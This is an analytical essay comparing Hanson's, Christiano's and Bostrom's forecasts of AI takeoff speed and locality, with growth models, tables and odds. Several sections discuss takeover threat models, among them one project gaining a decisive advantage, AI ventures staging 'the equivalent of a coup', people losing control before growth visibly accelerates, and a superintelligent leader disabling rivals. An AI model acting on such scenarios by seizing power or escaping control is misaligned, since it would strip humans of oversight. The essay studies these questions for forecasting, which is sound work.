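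### Why one project shouldn't get far ahead

Hanson's case against a local takeoff is compatible with fast AI progress, because it depends on how fast one system grows relative to everyone else. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) described the scenario he doubts, in which a small AI venture finds one extremely potent innovation and grows until it is "more powerful than the entire rest of the world put together" (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*). If the rest of the world is growing just as fast, even a very capable system stays a small part of it.

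In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knows is Engelbart's team, which demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968 but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

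He thinks the same is true of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a project can't get far ahead by discovering a single algorithm, because it would still lack most of the useful content that others have accumulated.

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when much of it arrives in a few large advances, and he argues that innovation usually isn't lumpy. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly over time, and the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Big ideas also tend to need many small complementary ones before they work. He accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

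His other main evidence is that citations have about the same distribution in every academic field, with the most-cited papers receiving a relatively small fraction of the total. I find this less convincing, because citation distributions may look the same even if the underlying progress is lumpier in some fields than in others. Hanson allows that fields may differ "in some more fundamental sense". He told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if people found single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

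A breakthrough gives its owner a lasting lead only if others can't use it. Hanson lists factors that affect how equal competitors are, including information leaks, shared standards and firms' dependence on one another for supplies. He thinks leaks explain why the farming and industrial revolutions produced much less unequal results than the origin of life, which left no trace of rival forms. Knowledge has become easier to copy since then, so he expects the next transition to be less unequal too.

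*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson 2019) also argues, by analogy with firms, that AI could consist of many specialised services from separate suppliers, as Eric Drexler proposes. Businesses often find it cheaper to buy something than to make it. They tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their central decisions and buy the rest, which is a reason to doubt Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that in vision and language, a single system trained on a whole task has beaten systems assembled from parts, so one general AI should eventually outperform a collection of services. Hanson answers that even the best current systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader ones will need more. General-purpose language models have since taken over many tasks that used to need separate programs, which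 supports Shah's view. But several companies sell such models, so a broad system doesn't automatically put one project in the lead.

*AI risk, again* lists further requirements for a local takeoff. The venture must keep others from using its innovation during the explosion, manage its enormous internal coordination problems, and run a system that has its own goals and isn't a mere tool. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build a productive economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. One commenter points out that this assumes the AI has already pulled ahead, and that its later abilities can't explain why nobody noticed or controlled its early growth.

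Hanson's own growth rates would make a head start very valuable, as in the earlier example of a six-month lead. Suppose the em economy starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every month while everything else barely grows. It overtakes the rest of the world in about ten months. If one firm owns all the ems, it will then dominate the world economy, unless rivals copy, buy or steal working ems first. Rivals may well do so, since an em is a file, but a smooth history of innovation doesn't guarantee that they will.

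### Whether a new growth mode is a jump

Hanson's switch from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few weeks is a large departure from the trend in world output, though he is often grouped with people who expect continuous progress because he thinks innovations are small. At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy doubles almost 23 times in a year, which is about 340 years of growth at the old rate. A doubling time of three months would still produce 60 years of growth in one year. Under AI Impacts' method, with annual figures and an exponential trend, the 2.3-week doubling time would count as a large jump and the three-month one as a moderate jump.

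Including earlier changes of mode in the trend would avoid this result, but the pattern would then rest on only a few transitions with very uncertain dates. A single hyperbola through the whole history would also make acceleration part of the trend, but Hanson found that the best one had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. His steps fit much better, so on his own account the next transition would break the trend in output.

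Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, largely accepts this. He distinguishes innovation from "meta-innovation", meaning improvements in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. He considers innovation smooth because it consists of many small, independent advances. Meta-innovation, in his view, is extremely lumpy, and almost all of it has come in four events: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He thinks one final key change probably caused each event, although that change may have needed several earlier ones first. This distinction makes his position consistent but weakens his case against Yudkowsky, who could reply that AI able to do AI research is exactly this kind of change. If so, smooth progress in ordinary innovation is poor evidence about how such AI would develop.

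People might still get some warning of a new growth mode. Hanson illustrates this with a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before (for example, 4.8% instead of 4.5%). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. This example assumes a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution, which Hanson thinks was gradual because farming and industry helped each other. Farming replaced hunting much more sharply because the two competed for land and labour.

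His formula for combining an old economy *x* with a new one *y* is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a higher *a* makes the switch sharper. He estimates *a* at 0.094 for industry and 2.4 for farming. At industry's value, the new economy catches up with the old one five to six years after that first 6% rise. At farming's value, by my calculation, it catches up in about three months. Ems compete directly with human workers, so farming may be the better precedent. If it is, economic statistics would give very little warning.

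Another problem is that emulation may be close to an all-or-nothing technology. If a team reproduced 99% of what matters in a brain, but the missing 1% included the ability to form new memories, the copy would be useless for almost any job. Most unfinished software has some value, but a partial em may have very little until one last scientific step turns it into a worker who can do anything the original person could.

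Hanson gives a partial reply in his growth paper, arguing that machine intelligence has no special date of invention because computers take over jobs only as they become cheap enough. If the first working em needs $10 million of computing a year to do a job that pays $100,000, hardly anyone will use it. If computing prices halve every two years, the em would take about thirteen years to become competitive. This reply works if hardware is the last obstacle. But if the hardest part is scanning brains or modelling their cells, computers may already be cheap enough when the first em works, and the economic effect could follow almost immediately. Hanson's more gradual model, in which machines take over one type of job after another, also fits specialised AI better than ems, since one em could do many types of job from the start.

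### What he had kept and changed by 2023

Hanson still expected another growth mode in 2022 and 2023, but his forecasts had become less specific. In 2000 he thought the change would probably come within a century and might bring a doubling time as short as two weeks. In 2022 he expected it within roughly 150 years, with doublings every few weeks to a few months. In March 2023 he forecast a decade-long transition to doublings every few months, but dated it only to "sometime in the next few centuries". He added that an even faster mode might follow within a year or two.

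He also became less sure of the cause. In 2022 Hanson still found the em scenario plausible, but it troubled him that ems would mainly add workers, while every speed-up in his history seemed to come from better ways of spreading innovations. He noted that writing and computers, which look like major improvements of this kind, didn't change the growth rate when they appeared. In 2023 he called an economy dominated by AI the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of ems or perhaps something more alien.

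Language models didn't persuade Hanson that a local takeoff was near. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems had "spooked a great many", and compared the alarm to earlier bursts of worry about automation, which he says have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. In 2019, before ChatGPT, he had put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers told him they weren't close. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* counters that failed predictions about weaker AI reveal little about a system that passes a critical threshold near human level.

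The same critic asks when extrapolating from economic history is legitimate, since nobody would use growth modes to predict whether a nuclear bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. A commenter, evidently Hanson since he defends "my estimating rates from historical trends", replies that the critic offers no other basis for estimating those rates and appeals only to uncertainty. I think both have a point. A few past transitions are some evidence about how fast an economy can change, but they can't rule out a kind of event that has never happened.

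Hanson's optimism about control depends mainly on locality. He expects some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humanity would be fine if each were only a small part of the world. He also thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would undermine this second reason, even if the gains were widely spread.

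### Hanson's scores

| Entry | Hanson's position |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Economic output |
| Start and end points | From the first noticeable rise in growth to a world economy growing at the new mode's rate |
| Clock | Calendar time |
| Continuity of innovation | Mostly small advances; no figure stated |
| Continuity of output | Moderate to large jump, at about 60 to 340 years of past growth in one year |
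| Speed | About a decade for the transition (2023), then doublings every few weeks or months |
| Locality | Spread across the economy; no leader's share stated |

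## Christiano: gradual change that ends in explosive growth

Christiano expects AI to bring explosive growth, as Hanson and Yudkowsky do. In *Takeoff speeds*, posted on 24 February 2018, he writes that an intelligence explosion seems very likely to him. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about the years before it. He thinks weaker AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds the most powerful kind. On Yudkowsky's view, powerful AI would arrive in a world that still looked much like 2018, except that one project was about to take over.

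### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's central argument has two premises, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce in an online discussion of the post. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would bring. If both premises hold, no single system transforms a normal world beyond recognition.

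Yudkowsky more or less grants the first premise but rejects the second. Christiano supports the second with the history of technology, in which cruder versions of an invention have usually been almost as useful as their replacements. He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception, and says he would be fairly persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for expecting one from nuclear weapons.

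He also gives an economic reason. Suppose a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. A jump therefore requires investors to have missed a huge opportunity. The argument is good when progress depends mainly on spending, but weaker if the decisive step is an idea that nobody had six months earlier.

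### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thinks the best argument for a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Our brains are only about three times the size of theirs, yet chimpanzees build almost nothing. If the "slightly worse" AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the economy would look normal until the last step. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander estimates that this would give about one year of warning. About seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared separate chimpanzees from humans, and he applies the same fraction to AI's history since 1955.

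Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproducing, not for skill at technology or science. Because it selects for whatever helps an animal reproduce now, it can leave easy improvements in other abilities untouched for millions of years. When one of those abilities starts to matter, it can improve very quickly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few chief executives would forget for so long. Christiano thinks an AI with a chimpanzee's level of ability, but optimised for usefulness, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

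Yudkowsky accepts that optimising for generality should change the curve somewhat, but he thinks human evolution still shows that a small change in design can open up many new fields at once. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't count for much. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, supports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Christiano's reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't establish that usefulness will grow smoothly. If generality is all-or-nothing, developers may be unable to build a half-general AI even if they badly want one.

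### Other arguments for a jump

*Takeoff speeds* answers several other arguments more briefly:

| Argument for a jump | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AGI will arrive as a side effect of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily |
| AGI depends on one missing insight, or "secret sauce" | This is historically uncommon, and AI applications have so far depended relatively little on key insights |
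| AI improves radically once it is universal, meaning able to learn anything given enough time | If universality is so useful, developers will sacrifice cost or speed to get it early, while their systems are still weak |
| Understanding "clicks", going from very little to almost everything | He doesn't yet see why it should |
| Powerful AI will be much quicker to deploy than current AI | Some AI in between will take an intermediate time to deploy |
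| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it |

The last two replies apply the central argument again, by pointing to a stage between the two extremes. They give reason to think such a stage is likely, but not that it will last long. Suppose today's AI takes five years to spread through the economy, a later system takes six months, and the most powerful one takes a day. If the most powerful system arrives two months after the intermediate one, the intermediate one will have had little effect.

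Christiano agrees that AI able to develop better AI leads to runaway growth, but he doesn't think this implies a discontinuity, because AI should speed up research significantly before it speeds it up radically. In 2022 he added that AI research is one job among many, so he expects AI to overtake people at AI research around the same time as at other jobs. He guessed that AI would overtake people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it overtook them at AI research. In Yudkowsky's terms, the multiplication factor *k* would pass 1 well before takeoff, while each round of improvement was still slow compared with the work of human researchers.

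Christiano expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median estimate of about a trillion. This prediction is much more useful to debate than the claim that mediocre systems come before great ones, because it specifies how large the earlier effects should be.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

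Christiano also proposed a test for slow takeoff, which AI Impacts quotes alongside Bostrom's definitions. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

The word "complete" matters because the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. If the two could overlap, almost any takeoff would qualify, since output that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, unless it fell over the first three.

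World output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles roughly every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Christiano describes a slow takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3% to 30% before reaching 3,000%, and a fast takeoff as one that skips the 30% stage.

His post *Hyperbolic growth* illustrates the kind of acceleration he has in mind:

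| Length of the doubling | Year in which it ends |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2025 |
| 10 years | 2035 |
| 5 years | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2042 |
| 1 year | 2043 |
| 6 months | Mid-2043 |

Christiano says he has little idea whether the sequence will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. It passes his test easily whenever it starts, because output grows about 2.6-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling. It is also extremely fast by ordinary standards, taking only eight and a half years from the start of the five-year doubling to the end of the six-month one.

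Christiano calls this "slow" because growth passes through the intermediate rates instead of skipping them, though he points out that it means AI has a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky objects that the effect comes sooner only relative to superintelligence, and that superintelligence itself may arrive later if takeoff is slow.

Christiano expects policymakers to have time to understand what is happening, and researchers to have time to test different approaches to safety. But he didn't intend "slow" to be reassuring. He thinks the takeoff will last only a few years, so people could easily fail to respond properly unless they prepare in advance.

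### Why smooth growth can fail the test

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a problem with the test. AI might improve gradually but remain a tiny part of the economy, and so barely affect world output, until shortly before it became transformative. Christiano answered in a comment with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output.

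To work through the model, fix human output at 1 and let AI output, *a*, multiply by *g* every year. World output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year later. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when:

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If *g* is 2 or less, world output never quite doubles in a year, because human output isn't growing. For higher values, one can calculate how much the economy grows in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts:

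| Yearly multiple of AI output (*g*) | World output four years before | World output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth over those four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.05 | 3.00 | 2.85-fold |
| 3 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 1.98-fold |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50-fold |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.125 | 1.125-fold |

At *g* = 3, world output almost exactly doubles over the four earlier years. Christiano's version also allows for some growth in human output, which is enough to complete the doubling. With 3% human growth, for example, world output grows about 2.2-fold. So in this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows up to about threefold a year and fast if it grows much more than that.

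At *g* = 10, the economy grows by only 12.5% over four years and then doubles in one. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output has grown at a constant rate of tenfold per year. The test therefore measures speed as well as continuity.

A takeoff can also include a sudden jump and still count as slow. Suppose world output is growing by 3% a year when an invention raises it by 80% overnight, and growth then returns to 3%. The jump equals about 20 years of growth at the earlier rate. Output doubles over the four years that include the jump, but not within any single year. If the first one-year doubling comes a decade later, the takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling finished first.

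### What might slow growth down or speed it up

When Christiano wrote his comment, he thought the economic output of AGI was already more than tripling each year. At that rate, the simple model would predict a fast takeoff, but he expected several things to slow it down.

The largest was complementarity: people and AI produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately. An AI that can do an hour's legal work but can't run a month-long case is still valuable to a lawyer who can, so it raises output well before it can replace anyone. Christiano guessed that there was a 30% chance that this difference in how long a task AI can manage would be enough on its own to make takeoff unambiguously slow. One commenter thinks complementarity is too low to matter in practice, but says that changing their mind about this would lead them to consider slow takeoff likely.

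Christiano also expected the need for capital to slow growth. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress. Part of AI's rapid growth also came from fast-rising investment, which is hard to keep multiplying once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

However, AI labour may concentrate in AI research, where relatively few people work. AI equivalent to several million workers would be a small addition to the world's labour force but could greatly speed up AI development. Extra AI systems also add little economic value at first, but Christiano expects them eventually to add at least as much as extra people. AI's economic value could therefore accelerate even if the technology improves at a steady rate.

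Much of the early work may be AI research, so the test's result depends on how one values that research. Christiano thinks some reasonable measures of output will show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. He imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its long-term worth, and considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by their measure. But the test is attractive mainly because it uses a familiar statistic, and no statistical office could calculate the aliens' figure.

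### Christiano's odds

Christiano is less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. In a 2021 thread, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%, and that of a slow one at 70%. He gave 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

In the same thread, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave roughly the reverse, with 70% on a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% by Christiano's test. The second figure was higher partly because of an argument that a complete four-year doubling requires many things to go right together. Someone has to develop AI that can speed up the economy that much, businesses have to use it widely, regulators have to let them, and the doubling has to finish before anyone reaches superintelligence.

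By the time he commented on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the increase was in worlds close to the boundary, where slightly slower economic growth would have met his test for a slow takeoff. His probability of a sudden leap with little economic warning had continued to fall and was below 10%. He had therefore become more confident that AI progress would be continuous, but less confident that takeoff would meet his test. Taken alone, the 40% to 50% figure could wrongly suggest that he had moved towards Yudkowsky.

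### A year's lead in an accelerating world

One project could still take control even if growth is gradual. Christiano thinks a 12-month lead in AGI might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But he thinks that once the world has sped up, getting such a lead would be about as hard as getting a far longer one today.

Baumann's "economic time" measures time by how much the economy grows. If the economy normally doubles every 20 years, one year of a four-year doubling contains five years' worth of normal growth, and a one-year doubling contains 20 years' worth. A one-year lead over everyone else during that faster doubling would be like a 20-year lead today, when few companies can stay even a few years ahead of all their competitors.

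A given lead still matters more when capability doubles faster, as in the earlier six-month example, but it is harder to obtain if the leader's rivals speed up too. Christiano expects them to, because he thinks firms will share AI-made improvements much as they share AI research now. He also expects the most powerful systems to come from large laboratories. He thinks important new ideas will reduce the computing power required by a factor of two or perhaps ten, not a hundred. If so, a small team with one clever idea would struggle to overtake everyone else.

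His argument would be much weaker if a leader kept its best AI for its own research. The leader could then go through far more economic time in a year than its rivals, which would make a 12-month lead easier to gain.

### Whether output is the right yardstick

Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by world output. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they may require different capabilities and take different lengths of time. He thinks the point of no return could well come before growth noticeably accelerates, which he defines as reaching around 9% a year or more.

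He suggests several ways this could happen:

- The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy.
- AI might be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, while one system costing a million dollars a day could still direct a political faction.
- A takeover might simply be quicker. Factories take years to build, and Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
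- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

Kokotajlo also uses European colonialism as a precedent. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. By 1700, however, before the industrial revolution began, European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. On Kokotajlo's reading, world output was still on its old trend then and didn't grow very fast until about 1850. A faster version of the same history could therefore include enormous shifts of power before economists noticed anything unusual.

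Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the countries doing the conquering. He used population as a rough guide:

| Period | UK population growth per year | World population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even the UK's earliest growth rate was high by the standards of the previous several thousand years. Christiano thinks the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven, with the world clearly in upheaval during the seven-year doubling, and he wouldn't be surprised if this happened. He also argued that developers can build and release AI products much faster than was possible with earlier technologies, so AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions appeared.

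Kokotajlo accepted that growth in the leading countries was a better measure than world growth, and that the colonial example supported his view less than he had thought. He still found an early point of no return plausible, while Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first.

Kokotajlo's objection undermines any inference that a slow takeoff would give people enough warning to stay safe, but it doesn't show that Christiano's forecast is wrong. World output could double in four years and then in one, as Christiano expects, after people had already lost control. Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including whether smaller failures have alerted people to the danger and whether power is spread among many parties. These conditions bear more directly on safety but are much harder to measure.

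Even if control isn't in question, output statistics might also understate how much AI has improved production of the goods it can make. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper to produce and the other half stays the same. A fixed basket of goods that used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the economy can produce about 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about $50, and output only doubles.

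### Christiano's scores

Christiano doesn't say how many years of past progress the largest step would equal, but we can estimate it from his test. If the trend is fixed at 3% growth a year, an economy growing fast enough to double in four years moves about five years further ahead of the trend each year, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. An economy that doubles in one year moves about 22 years further ahead, which is a moderate jump. But if observers have already updated their trend to the four-year doubling, the one-year doubling puts output only three years ahead. His takeoff is therefore continuous if one expects growth to keep accelerating, but not if one expects it to stay at 3%.

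| Entry | Christiano's position |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Economic output, as a guide to AI's overall effect on the world |
| Start and end points | From a complete four-year doubling of world output to the first one-year doubling |
| Clock | Calendar time for the test; economic growth for judging how hard a lead is to win |
| Continuity | No substantial jump on an accelerating trend; a moderate jump of about 22 years on a fixed 3% trend |
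| Speed | A few years, with doubling times continuing to shrink |
| Locality | Several large developers share the lead; a 12-month lead might be decisive but would be very hard to win |

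## Bostrom: how long the step from human level to superintelligence takes

Christiano's test uses only world output, so it doesn't need a definition of human-level AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how long the most capable AI system would take to go from roughly human ability to ability far beyond that of humanity as a whole.

### When takeoff starts and ends

Bostrom starts the clock at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and technology available in a developed country. He stops it at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Both marks refer to the people of 2014, so they don't move if AI tools later make everyone more capable. He then sorts takeoffs by duration:

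| Takeoff | Duration | How people could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use institutions and systems that already exist, without time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on earlier preparations, or at most take some simple action planned in advance |

Bostrom's categories here don't cover a takeoff lasting several weeks, though he calls it fast in the following chapter. The moderate range is also very wide, since a government could do far more in eight years than in two months.

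Of the closest precedents, the agricultural revolution took centuries to millennia and the industrial revolution took decades to centuries, so Bostrom accepts that the historical base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, and he organises his reasons around a single equation.

### Effort divided by resistance

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

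Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. For example, if ten engineers raise a system's score by 20 points one year and the same ten raise it by only 5 points the next, its recalcitrance has quadrupled.

Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, describes the equation as true by definition, so it can't show on its own that takeoff will be fast. The argument depends on how effort and recalcitrance change near human level.

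Recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easiest improvements, but it can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy at the edges, harder in the middle and easy again when few pieces remain. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is fairly high for most ways of raising intelligence without AI, such as better schooling or better-run organisations. He thinks it could drop for machines around human level.

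With brain emulation, the hardest part may be scanning a brain and turning the scans into a working model. After that, programmers can improve the emulation by editing software, until the easy gains run out and recalcitrance rises again. With other kinds of AI, the gains could come from three places:

- **Algorithms.** If one missing insight has held the field back, finding it could take an AI from below human level to far above it.
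- **Content.** An AI that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- **Hardware.** If the AI runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. If it already needs a supercomputer, scaling it up would cost far more.

Bostrom calls such unused reserves "overhangs". Grace doubts that many would remain by the time AI reached human level. She asks why a human-level AI that could read extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet during its development. Language models support her view, because developers trained them on much of the public web while they were still far below human level at most tasks. One commenter on her post suggests that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all, but adds that this wouldn't explain why the ability appears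 so suddenly.

### The crossover

Bostrom argues that the effort going into improving the system would grow even without an overhang. He calls this effort optimization power and divides it into work by the project's own staff, relevant work by the rest of the world, and work by the AI itself. At human level, most of the effort still comes from people. A promising system then attracts more researchers, money and computers. As it improves, it does more of the work, until it contributes more than everyone else combined. After this point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, any gain in the system's ability produces a proportional gain in the effort going into its next improvement.

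Grace uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast as before. To reach the crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its own employees need to do their work.

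She also questions how much research speeds up when investment grows. Funding for renewable energy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply around 1980, yet she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress. This is only one field, and she didn't investigate further. More generally, she objects that many projects attract more effort without ever producing anywhere near as much of their own inputs as the rest of the world does. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort would grow or how capable an AI must be to reach the crossover, so his argument gives little idea of how long the human-driven part of takeoff would last.

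### Two growth curves

Suppose the AI now supplies all the effort, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value *R*, then:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*, which gives *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*R*)

Here *I*₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69*R*. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds if improvements need only software, but longer if they need new computers or factories.

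Now suppose recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, and equals 1/(*kI*) for some constant *k*. Then:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², which gives *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*)

The quantity 1/*I* starts at 1/*I*₀ and falls at the constant rate *k*. It reaches zero at time 1/(*kI*₀), when *I* becomes infinite. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to *I*, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the AI improves by the same amount every month.

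Bostrom works through a similar case in which people continue to help. Before the crossover, they supply a constant effort *c*, and the AI's ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of chips and software together. Constant effort can produce that doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals *c*, so total effort has doubled and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The table compares this with the two simpler cases, starting from the same ability and recalcitrance:

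| After the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effort only, constant recalcitrance | 18 months | 15 years | Never |
| AI's effort only, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* | 13 months | 25.9 months | 26 months |
| AI and people, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | 17.97 months | 18 months |

In Bostrom's example, the thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months. If that gain is enough for strong superintelligence, the example is a moderate takeoff by his definition, even before adding the time between human level and the crossover. A takeoff lasting hours would need a much faster starting pace or a much larger fall in recalcitrance.

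The example also assumes that constant effort produced the historical trend. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that the chip industry's investment and workforce grew, but suggests that adding software progress might bring the doubling time per unit of input back to about 18 months. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, however, the same trend would imply constant recalcitrance, and a thousandfold gain from the AI's own effort would take 15 years. Later modellers try to measure directly how progress responds to effort, using *r*, the returns to software research.

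### Smooth curves and possible leaps

Both of these curves are smooth, and Bostrom doesn't measure takeoff against past trends, but one can apply AI Impacts' method to his example. At the old rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 15 years. The AI achieves it in 18 months, which puts it about 13 years ahead of the old exponential trend. That would be a moderate jump if one counts the whole rise as a single step.

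Bostrom also allows for a true leap, in which a late insight takes an AI past human level "without even touching the intermediary rungs". In another example, an AI combines specialised techniques with a general reasoning system and uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised techniques always score 50, while the general system scores 10, then 20, 40 and 80. The AI's overall score would be 50, 50, 50 and 80, so observers would see no progress until the general system overtook the specialised techniques.

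Grace objects that this example shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, since the general system was improving easily all along. She accepts that a late insight could cause a leap, but says that large leaps of this kind are rare and that the same could be said of any technology. Bostrom's examples therefore show that a jump is possible without giving much reason to expect one.

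### From a short takeoff to a single leader

In the next chapter, Bostrom relates locality to the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leading project will finish before the rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

To estimate how far apart rivals might be, Bostrom looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

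| Technology | Approximate gap between leader and follower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile carrying several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

With these gaps, no follower would have started before the leader finished a one-week takeoff. Three would have started during a one-year takeoff, and all six during a ten-year one. But six military and space programmes are a small sample, and Bostrom says the exact gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. He thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI because they don't need new physical infrastructure. For example, British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics didn't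 discover them until 1976 and 1978. Gaps between current AI developers would be more direct evidence than either of these historical comparisons.

One project can also reach superintelligence well before another even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the leader finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches the crossover in month 15 and finishes in month 18. For six months only the leader is superintelligent, which Bostrom thinks would let it disable the rival and make its lead permanent.

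This assumes that the rival can't shorten its own takeoff by copying the leader. Bostrom recognises that imitation usually helps followers, but thinks a leader might get so far ahead that others couldn't use its advances. An AI also has no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets. But he notes that an early self-improving AI could be especially easy to steal because it is software. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord add that a commercial developer might license copies of its AI, and that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to catch up.

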